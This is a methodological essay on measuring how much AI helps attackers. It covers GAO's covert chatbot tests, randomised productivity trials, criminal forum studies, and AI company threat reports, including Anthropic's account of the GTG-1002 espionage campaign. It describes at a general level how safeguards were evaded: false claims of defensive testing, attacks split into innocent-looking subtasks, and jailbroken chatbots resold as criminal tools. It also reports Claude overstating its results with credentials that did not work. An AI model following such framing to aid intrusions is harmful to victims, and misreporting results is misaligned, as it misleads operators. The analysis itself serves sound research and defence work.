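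But the investigators built no device and carried out no attack, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. "Viable" is a forecast by experts, who may be the wrong people to predict what a beginner will do. A bomb squad commander can fill in a missing step without noticing the gap, but a beginner can't, and may also be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one the chatbot gave an hour earlier.

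The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how wide this gap can be. Most of the AI users who requested the right materials for assembling DNA still failed, yet a specialist shown only those requests might have judged every attempt feasible. The trial's failure rate doesn't apply to bombs or power lines, but specialists assessing those cases can make the same kind of error.

GAO withheld the prompts, the technical details of the attacks and the techniques for getting round the safeguards. Publishing any of these would have been reckless. GAO also did not say which company's chatbot was Platform A, B, C or D. As a result, outsiders cannot repeat the test or check the experts' judgement, and must rely on GAO's reputation for careful work. GAO shared its findings with the companies that asked, but Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify them.

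### A rate and a single success

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten chatbots. They put 18 scenarios to the chatbots and collected 720 responses, an average of four per chatbot in each scenario. About three quarters of the responses were labelled "actionable assistance".

The 720 responses are enough to estimate how often chatbots help, which GAO could not do with four tests. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The margin of error on the three-quarters figure is wider than the roughly 3 percentage points that 720 independent responses would give, because many of the responses came from the same chatbot or the same scenario. An average over ten chatbots can also hide big differences between them.

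The larger uncertainty is in the label "actionable," which describes the text of an answer. The rate depends on where the graders draw the line. A loose rule would count any accurate answer that a planner could use, including the opening hours of a public building, so almost any chatbot that answers ordinary questions would have a high rate. A strict rule would count an answer only if it got the user past a step that would otherwise have stopped them, and graders can't tell from the response what would have stopped the user.

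According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the covert test and found that three fell short of its current policy. That is under 1%, compared with 75% in the earlier test. The two figures are compatible because they cover different questions and different sets of chatbots, and OpenAI was judging its own product against its own policy.

Safeguards with a 1% failure rate can still fail against someone who asks many questions. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of revealing something harmful, a person who asked 325 questions would have a 96% chance of getting at least one such answer. A persistent user who learns from each refusal may have an even better chance. Someone can also assemble a plan from answers that would each be judged harmless on their own.

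Walsh described a similar exchange about more than 300 prompts. Representatives of one company pointed out that a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and the rest to milder alternatives. Walsh granted that these figures almost made the safeguards look good, but GAO had still got the information it was after. Whether any prompt succeeds is the right measure for a single determined attacker. The share of acceptable answers is more useful for estimating what happens when many people ask once and give up.

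### The objection that the models have changed

All four companies told GAO their products had improved since the tests. Google said GAO had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. Companies had made the same objection to the test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN.

The objection that the tested models are out of date is usually true, and it limits what the results show about today's products. GAO tested in the spring and published in November, and AI companies release new models every few months. But investigators always need time to check and publish their results, so if regulators accepted this objection as a complete answer, they could never count a covert test against anyone.

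For an attack in April 2026, the relevant models are those available at the time, regardless of later improvements. For a decision about a current model, somebody needs to run the test again. A company can't show that the problem is fixed by listing its new safeguards, since the old ones also looked adequate until someone tried to get round them. GAO's test came about a month after the March publication. It used different scenarios, so it was not a retest, but it shows that any fixes the makers of the four most used chatbots had made by then were not enough to stop a determined tester.

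Anthropic went further than the others. It did not dispute that such a tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and Mascaro quotes it as taking the finding seriously. But it objected to the comparison between models. That objection is reasonable, because each chatbot faced only one scenario, once, which is too little to rank them fairly. GAO at least discouraged such rankings by concealing which chatbot was which.

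### Availability and uplift

The statement "AI helped the attacker" contains five claims, and covert tests support the second, that the model gave relevant help. The first is true only in the sense that an investigator used a model. There was no attack for the help to be used in or to improve, and no harm followed. FedScoop quotes GAO's conclusion that it could have caused grave harm "had we been malicious actors and carried out the plans", but nobody tested carrying them out.

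If a company claimed that its chatbot would never have helped a particular attacker in the spring of 2026, GAO's results would be a good reason to doubt the claim. They could not show that the chatbot did help, because that would require the attacker's own log.

Covert tests measure what can be called availability, which is whether a model will give relevant help to someone who tries to get it. Uplift is the difference that help makes. Suppose 10 investigators each ask a chatbot for a plan and all 10 get a feasible one, so availability is 100%. If 9 of another 10 could produce an equally good plan in the same time with a search engine, the uplift in planning is 10 percentage points, and if none could, it is 100. The covert test gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't measure how often people succeed without AI.

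GAO states that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms had turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". For example, cutting two working weeks (80 hours) to 12 hours would make planning almost seven times as fast, a large throughput uplift. But GAO's summary gives no measured time for anyone working without AI, so "weeks or months" is best read as an informed guess. The summary describes experts checking the chatbots' plans, not experts or investigators producing rival plans from web searches or their own knowledge.

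The guess may well be right, since chatbots can quickly collect scattered information and put it in order. But the time saved might not matter to an attacker, because a few weeks of reading may not hold back someone who spends months acquiring materials and working up the courage to act. GAO's statement that nothing was new does not rule out capability uplift either, since a person who doesn't know what to look for may be unable to find public information. A study with a comparison group, as in the randomised trials, could test both possibilities.

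### Why a regulator might not need uplift

One reply is that a regulator judging safeguards should ask whether they worked, not whether the chatbot's help provided uplift. If a shop sells beer to a teenager sent by an inspector, it has failed in its duty to refuse, even if the shop next door would have sold it too. AI companies likewise have policies against helping with attacks, and a covert test shows whether their chatbots follow those policies under pressure.

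GAO's results strengthen this reply. All four chatbots gave help, so each company could argue that its model made no difference because an attacker it turned away could have used one of the other three. If a regulator accepted that argument, four companies could together give an attacker a great deal of uplift without any of them being responsible for any of it. A standard based on availability rules out that argument.

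A regulator who punished companies for every answer that could help an attacker would push them to refuse chemistry students and electrical engineers too. Deciding which answers are worth blocking, even though legitimate users would lose them too, requires at least a rough idea of how much they would help an attacker.

A pass-or-fail result is also too crude to distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had already stated in December 2025, the month the audit began, that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. Suppose that a skilled tester succeeds 95% of the time against weak safeguards and 80% of the time against strong ones. A success is then only about 1.2 times as likely with weak safeguards as with strong ones, so it barely changes the odds that the safeguards are weak. The hours and skill a tester needed and the number of accounts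 lost would reveal far more about how good the safeguards are.

A covert test that ends when the chatbot produces a plan cannot measure whether later safeguards would have prevented an attack. Anthropic told GAO that it layers its protections, assuming that any single one can be defeated. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account after the testing had ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, although GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. The investigators still got the information, but with a real attacker, a suspension followed by a call to the police might still have prevented the attack.

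Availability is therefore a reasonable test of whether a company's safeguards did what it promised, but a poor test of how much danger its model adds. GAO could have learned something about that added danger with little extra work. It could have given the same two scenarios to other investigators with only a search engine, timed them, and asked the same experts to judge all the plans without knowing which ones came from a chatbot. A handful of runs wouldn't give a precise estimate, but they would replace the guess of "weeks or months" with a measurement.

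## What users and attackers say about AI's help

GAO's "weeks or months" was an outsider's guess at how long planning takes without AI. Even people who use AI usually have to guess how much time it saves them, because they have done the job only once, with AI.

What people say about AI's help can be wrong because they misjudge or misremember what happened, see help because they expected it, or have something to gain by misleading the listener. Experiments on lawful users have measured errors caused by misjudgement and expectation. Motives to mislead matter most among offenders, about whom there is much less evidence.

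### A speed-up that wasn't there

The best measurement of the gap between how much people think AI helped them and how much it did comes from software development. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers knew the code well, having contributed to the same projects for five years on average. They listed in advance tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's early-2025 Claude models.

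Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning who read a description of the trial were even further off, forecasting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, a developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time would conclude that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

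The developers reported usable times for each task but badly misjudged how AI had affected those times. The slowdown was calculated from times they reported after each task, many of which the researchers could compare with screen recordings. The developers could also tell in advance which tasks would be long. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect match.

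The recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking answers. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may feel shorter, but the trial did not test this.

### The slowdown is out of date

The slowdown was measured in early 2025. In a second trial, which began that August, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers to work on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

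Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that they thought would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

Losing such tasks lowers the measured benefit only if developers can tell where AI helps most, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they can. Still, the tools had improved a lot, and METR is probably right that they were saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier.

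People's claims have grown as well. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive display of their data in an afternoon, but wouldn't have thought it worth building without AI.

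METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is far from representative.

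These findings don't provide a standard correction for an attacker's claim. The 39-point gap comes from 16 developers using tools that are now old, and users don't always stay optimistic. The novices in the laboratory trial came to see AI as less helpful as the weeks went by.

### An ordinary mouse with an AI label

Some people report help from AI when there is no AI. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) describes a placebo experiment in which 28 students clicked on targets, using the same ordinary computer mouse in every round. The researchers described the mouse truthfully for one round. For another, they said that predictive AI was correcting the cursor's path, and for another, that AI was adjusting the path using signals from a sensor under the student's other hand.

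Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and 5.6 for each of the supposed AI versions. After each round, they rated their workload, their own performance and how usable the mouse was. Neither these ratings nor the students' speed or accuracy differed significantly between rounds.

This suggests that people drop a false expectation once they have tried the product, but in interviews at the end, most of the students still said they had noticed some AI support. They called the "predictive" mouse smoother or faster, and none suspected a trick, even when the interviewer asked about deception. Several did wonder whether they had improved with practice.

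Police and journalists usually interview people some time after the event rather than giving them scored questionnaires after each attempt, so the experiment's interviews matter more than its ratings for judging testimony. The experiment was small, and clicking on targets is very different from planning a crime. The ratings may not always be so resistant either. Von Felten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated their own performance higher even after using a sham AI.

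### What offenders tell one another

No comparable experiment has tested offenders' beliefs. The nearest thing is what they write on the forums where they trade tools and advice.

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied conversations from January to July 2025. They searched the archive of Flare, a company that monitors criminal forums, and kept 163 relevant threads out of 12,707. The threads contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Some of the forums are open to beginners, and others vet their members.

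The most common subject of the conversations was how to use ordinary products such as ChatGPT for crime, including how to get around their safeguards. Contributors had more ideas for scams and fraud than for malware. Several complained that AI wrote faulty code and gave beginners a false idea of their own abilities. Dupont and colleagues concluded that offenders were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* says these findings are probably outdated. That seems right, since the conversations took place months before the agents that solved RAND's hacking challenges were released.

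*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study from the University of Cambridge and two other British universities, covers a longer period. It uses CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025. The researchers read about 3,200 of these closely, and later read another 575 from a sample that ran to July 2026.

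People who could already program said that AI saved them time on routine coding, while beginners got less from it than from ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software vulnerability. AI mattered most in schemes that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. From January 2026 many more forum members used Claude for coding, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

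If these accounts are accurate, AI helped skilled offenders get somewhat more done in the same time and gave beginners little new capability. But the researchers warn that people are very bad at estimating their own productivity.

Such accounts are also hard to count accurately. Hughes and colleagues had a language model sort the threads, and it labelled 106 of them as describing someone who had overcome a barrier with AI. When the researchers read the threads, they found that the model had chosen the wrong label almost every time, so they did not use the counts.

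### What silence on a forum can mean

Much of the Cambridge argument depends on what the researchers did not find. They argue that if AI were turning beginners into capable hackers, forum members would be sharing guides and selling tools based on it. This is reasonable because someone with a working method can earn money and admiration by showing it off.

Two of the researchers' own observations weaken the argument. When members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, so a useful product led to no trade on the forum. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites also peaked early and then declined. The researchers think this may be because the method worked and people had fewer questions.

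Counts of AI terms are ambiguous for the same reason. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) covers discussion of fraud on Dread, a dark web forum. AI terms appear in 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments, and 62% of those posts and comments are in the hacking section. Fraudsters may rarely use AI, or they may use it so routinely that they see no reason to mention it.

Many offenders never post on forums. The Cambridge study covers forums open to anyone, so it misses invitation-only groups, larger gangs and people who talk only in private. The 2025 sample includes some vetted forums, but members may still keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* adds that sophisticated attackers rarely share information on these channels, and that the posts are seldom about a specific attack. Cybercrime forums also reveal little about people planning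 a shooting or a bombing.

The forums also include undercover analysts from police and security companies, who have to post regularly to be believed. Dupont and colleagues could not tell how many of their 1,661 contributors were analysts.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

Sellers of criminal AI tools have the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products in 50 threads. According to one contributor, the website for FraudGPT promised possibilities "limited only by your imagination". Experienced members dismissed several of these tools as scams, or as ordinary chatbots with a prompt that bypassed their safeguards.

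Hackers admire skill, so a forum member may exaggerate AI's help to look up to date, or play it down to look talented. One member claimed to have used DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to write several programs for taking over victims' computers and stealing cryptocurrency. Another replied that they could write code without a crutch. Neither offered any proof. One contributor argued that good malware needs more originality than AI can offer, then admitted, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here".

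Other offenders have reasons to hide their use of AI. Experienced forum members believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating with the police, and one advised the others to remove anything confidential from their questions. Someone with a profitable method may also want to keep it from competitors.

An arrested suspect may have reasons both to exaggerate AI's help and to play it down. Saying that a chatbot suggested the plan shifts some of the blame, but admitting to weeks of asking it questions is evidence of premeditation. A suspect's claim that AI did or didn't make the difference is therefore weak evidence by itself.

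Forum discussion can also simply repeat the news. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of voice cloning and faked video in scams was mostly about reports in the cybersecurity press. A security company that cites these threads as a sign of criminal interest is treating its own industry's publicity as evidence.

Dupont and colleagues suggest that police flood the forums with bogus AI tools and plant stories about criminals whose use of AI exposed them. This might well slow the spread of AI among offenders, but anyone who studied the forums afterwards could mistake the planted stories for real testimony.

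### What makes an account stronger

The developers in the first METR trial were much better at reporting what had happened than at judging what AI had changed. An investigator should therefore ask about events, including what the person had already tried, how long each attempt took, what the model got wrong and what the person did next. The answers can show that the model gave relevant help and that the person used it. But the user has no special authority on the separate question of whether the act went better than it would have without AI.

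Two forum posts from 2024 in the Cambridge study illustrate the difference. One person had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting emails, and none did what they needed. ChatGPT then produced one that worked first time. Another person called the tools "a real time saver". The first post is much better evidence because it includes the alternatives that failed and describes the task in enough detail for someone else to try it. Even so, an eleventh script might have worked. Outsiders also can't look up the original post, because Hughes and colleagues altered all their quotations to protect the forum members.

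The writer posted straight away, so the account is less likely to contain errors of memory, but it could still be wrong in other ways. The students in the mouse experiment gave their interviews straight after the last round, and most still described help that did not exist.

A statement is also more convincing if it costs the speaker something. Sellers praise their tools whether or not they work. If praise is 95% likely for a good tool and 90% likely for a useless one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and a buyer learns almost nothing from it. An admission that the tool is trivial might be 20% likely if that is true and 2% likely if it is false, a ratio of 10. (These percentages are invented.)

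Hughes and colleagues found an admission of this kind from people who said they were the developers of a much-publicised criminal chatbot. After it left the market, these people wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They also named the freely available model behind it, so others could test whether that model did just as well. But they were also complaining about press coverage, and making the product sound trivial was a good way to escape attention. If that motive raised the chance of a false admission from 2% to 10%, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2.

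## AI companies' logs: an espionage campaign and 832 banned accounts

AI companies can check a user's account of how a model helped against their logs, which record the exchange. If the model works as an agent, the logs also contain its commands and their results. Logs are far more detailed than a forum post or a confession, but outsiders rarely read them. Instead, they get a report in which the company has picked the cases, summarised the logs and drawn the conclusions.

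### The campaign Anthropic called GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that someone was using Claude Code to break into computer networks. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins but gave no exact number.

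The hackers first told Claude, falsely, that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked innocent on their own. A person chose the target. Claude then scanned the network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, and a person approved the attack. Once inside, Claude tried stolen credentials, searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy. People decided what data to take.

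Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Anyone who reads the log later has to check them too, because if Claude wrote that it had got into an account, the log proves only that Claude wrote this. The break-ins that Anthropic confirmed are therefore much better evidence than those that Claude only reported.

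Guru and colleagues later published more technical detail. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud network. It collected keys and access tokens there, used them to reach other systems, and packed up tens of thousands of internal records. A person directed the final download. This sequence is more informative about how Claude helped than the headline figure that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

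### What the 80 to 90% measures

The percentage refers to "tactical work", meaning the hands-on steps of the attack rather than choosing targets and deciding when to proceed. Anthropic based it on the pace of the operation, volume of requests and patterns of activity. The report gives no formula or unit.

The share of the work attributed to people depends on the unit used to measure it. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shortest times are paired with the person's shortest, and the longest with the longest, people account for only 3 to 5% of the total time. Counting important decisions instead of minutes would give people a much larger share.

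A bigger problem is that nobody knows how much work the campaign took in total. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only what happens on Claude, so its logs leave out the hours that the hackers spent building their software or working with other tools. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, which may not have used Claude. The 80 to 90% is best read as a rough share of the work that Anthropic could see or infer.

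At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic took this as proof that Claude was working autonomously and not just advising someone. Nobody types that fast, so the operation must have been automated, but ordinary scanning software has sent many requests per second for decades. One would need to see the content of the requests to show that Claude did something an older program couldn't.

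Even an exact percentage would not measure uplift. Suppose a group breaks into 5 of 30 targets in a month, with AI doing 85% of the work. If the same people would have broken into the same 5 that month using ordinary tools, AI saved them effort but did not change the outcome. Now suppose AI does only 5% of the work, but that 5% is writing an exploit that nobody in the group could write. If every attack needs that exploit, all five break-ins depend on AI.

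The percentage alone isn't enough to calculate how much labour AI saved, because the saving depends on how much of Claude's work people would otherwise have done by hand. If they would have done all of it, doing only 15% lets the same staff run 1/0.15, or nearly seven, times as many attacks. But suppose half of Claude's 85% was work that ordinary software could have done, or was wasted on things like imaginary credentials. Without Claude, people would then have had to do 15% plus 42.5%, or 57.5%, and the gain falls to about 3.8 times. The report doesn't include enough information to tell which figure is closer. Some throughput uplift is still the most plausible reading, since the hackers got hours of network work for minutes of attention.

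Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks like this. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic itself described the group as well resourced and professionally run.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more relevant case. A single French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media organisations. The hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. The log records the request, the working exploit and the break-in, which covers the first three of the five claims in "AI helped the attacker". For the fourth, Anthropic relies on its investigators' judgement that campaigns like this would have required many skilled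 operators a year earlier. They may well be right, but the comparison with a year earlier rests on an estimate.

### What outside researchers could not check

Many security researchers did not believe the GTG-1002 report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one of them, Daniel Card, calling it "a marketing stunt". Another, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces attackers leave behind, such as internet addresses and file names. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" and made the same complaint as Beaumont.

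The complaint is fair, because other companies can use a list of indicators to search their own records for the same attacker. If several had found matching addresses from September 2025, that would be independent evidence that the campaign happened.

But indicators would not have confirmed the 80 to 90% figure. A victim's server records the commands it received, and those commands may look the same whether a person, a script or Claude wrote them. An outsider would need Anthropic's logs, or a copy recovered from the attackers' machines, to check the AI's part in the attack.

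Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several newer operations, such as internet addresses and domains the attackers used.

Other critics doubted that AI could have done what Anthropic described. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of a security firm, who refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Researchers cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* had found that agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps on their own, and that they automated attacks little better than much older tools.

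This objection is weaker now that AI agents have solved all of RAND's hacking challenges. Those agents were newer than the models GTG-1002 used, so their success makes Anthropic's account more believable but doesn't confirm it.

Beaumont also pointed out that the attackers had invented nothing new. Anthropic's report supports this, since it describes a toolkit made up overwhelmingly of open-source security tools. But throughput uplift doesn't require new techniques, so their absence isn't evidence against it.

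In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the computer scientist Toby Murray advises organisations to invest in security whatever the details of this campaign. An organisation deciding whether to improve its defences needs to forecast future attacks, and for that it hardly matters whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work in this one.

### A risk score for 832 banned accounts

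One spectacular case is weak evidence of how attackers usually use AI. To get a broader picture, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

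Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score between 0 and 100, which is the sum of three components.

| Component | Points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection and other intelligence about the actor |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and the interface, with agents and programmatic access scoring highest |
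| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators |

Risk formulas in cybersecurity traditionally multiply such components, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added the components instead, so that an account would still stand out if one was missing or unclear. They give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally builds a self-spreading exploit, with no intent to harm. Another example is a criminal who has used Claude to write working malware but has no known victim. Multiplication would give both a zero, though a security team would want to know about both.

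Adding the scores is a sensible way to decide which accounts to look at first, but an actor can score many points without getting much help from the model. In an invented example, an experienced extortionist who has already stolen a company's files asks Claude Code to sort a list of file names, which any spreadsheet could do. The extortionist might get 30 points for threat, 10 for vulnerability (mostly for using an agent) and 25 for impact, a total of 65. A beginner gets Claude to write working malware they could never have written alone, but investigators find no victim. The beginner might get 12, 30 and 8, a total of 50. The extortionist scores 15 points more, although AI made far more difference to the beginner.

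Multiplying the components would not fix this, since the extortionist would still score higher, 7,500 to 2,880. Only the vulnerability component is about the model's help, and it measures what the model could enable but doesn't subtract what the person could have done without it. Guru and colleagues describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not predictions of whether an attack will succeed.

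They don't always keep to this. At one point they treat the highest-scoring accounts as the ones that got the most uplift, which the score doesn't measure. They also report that accounts using Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring method itself, because lateral movement is one of the most heavily weighted activities.

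The score does reflect more than the number of techniques used. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts had used more than 30.

### Why the share of riskier accounts rose

In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, though they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

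Better detection alone could have raised the riskier share of banned accounts from 33% to 56% if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching riskier attackers and no better at catching the rest. Suppose that 200 riskier attackers and 800 low-risk ones use Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 50 of the riskier ones and 100 of the others in the first half, 33% of the banned accounts are riskier. If it catches 127 and 100 in the second half, the share is 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

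That would be a large improvement for one year, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. It could easily explain a good part of it, because after GTG-1002 Anthropic expanded its detection and improved the classifiers that look for cyberattacks.

The way Guru and colleagues selected accounts may also have affected the scores. They chose the 832 from the accounts Anthropic banned because these had enough detail to identify the techniques. Someone who spends days inside a network with an agent leaves much more detail than someone who asks for one phishing email. If investigators documented serious cases more thoroughly in the second half, more of those cases would have qualified. Scores could also have risen because the models improved, since a request earns more points for vulnerability when the model is better able to fulfil it.

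Changes in what people asked for provide some support for the researchers' interpretation. Account discovery, in which an attacker already inside a network looks for valid accounts, rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. But these figures come from the same selected accounts, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, describes the rise as "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous. That wording is better, because the evidence is also consistent with improved detection.

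### Looking for effects outside the platform

OpenAI's threat reports mostly cover scams and propaganda, and include a section on impact for each case. To write that section, investigators search the internet to find out what happened after the text left ChatGPT.

One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) comes close to an experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

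OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Because the same model wrote all the tweets, follower counts are a good explanation of why some did better than others, but the comparison can't show whether AI helped. Showing that would require tweets written by people and posted by the same accounts.

Another case in the February report gives some idea of what happens when a model refuses to help. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, apparently none of them made with its models. The videos had single-digit views, and the most viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had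 108.

The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, so that help was not necessary. Whether ChatGPT would have made the campaign more effective is unknown. The campaign did use other AI, according to the user's reports, which described Chinese models running on the operators' own computers.

For scams, OpenAI often has to rely on the criminals' own figures. Messages from one romance scam in Cambodia suggested that the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim.

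In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two campaigns with more visible effects. Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and Iranian operatives invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. OpenAI rated the campaigns 5 and 4 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads, from 1 to 6. A 1 means the operation stayed within one community on one platform, and a 4 means it reached mainstream media. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), these were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact.

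The operatives said that news outlets had picked up some of their false stories, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A published article that anyone can look up is better evidence than their own claim. An official denial is also better evidence, because officials have little reason to deny a story that nobody has noticed.

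The ratings apply to whole operations, though. The Russian one has OpenAI's highest impact rating, but ChatGPT's part in it was modest. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and most of the time OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it to forge leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was apparently original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians.

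That paperwork gave the investigators useful information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). It is less reliable as a record of success, because people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

Anthropic also looks for outside effects when it investigates propaganda. Its September 2026 report describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Hardly any real readers responded, and Anthropic rated the operation 2. AI may have greatly increased the agency's output, but there is no sign that it changed anyone's mind.

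Investigators can do this for propaganda because it has to be public to work. But victims of espionage often say nothing, and some never find out they were spied on.

### What a log contains and what it leaves out

An expert who has the exact requests and replies can judge whether the model's help was relevant and correct. The timestamps can show the kind of failure followed by success that has a high likelihood ratio. Companies could publish more of these sequences with the dangerous details removed. Readers would learn more from them than from a percentage or a score.

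Intent is harder to establish. GTG-1002 claimed to be testing defences, and genuine testers send many of the same requests. Investigators have to infer a user's intent from whom they target, how persistent they are and how they try to hide.

With an ordinary chatbot, the log also ends when the answer appears on the screen. OpenAI banned accounts used to draft emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, which looked like a foreign intelligence service trying to recruit them. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails. An agent's log covers more of what happened, because the model carries out the step itself and the log records the result.

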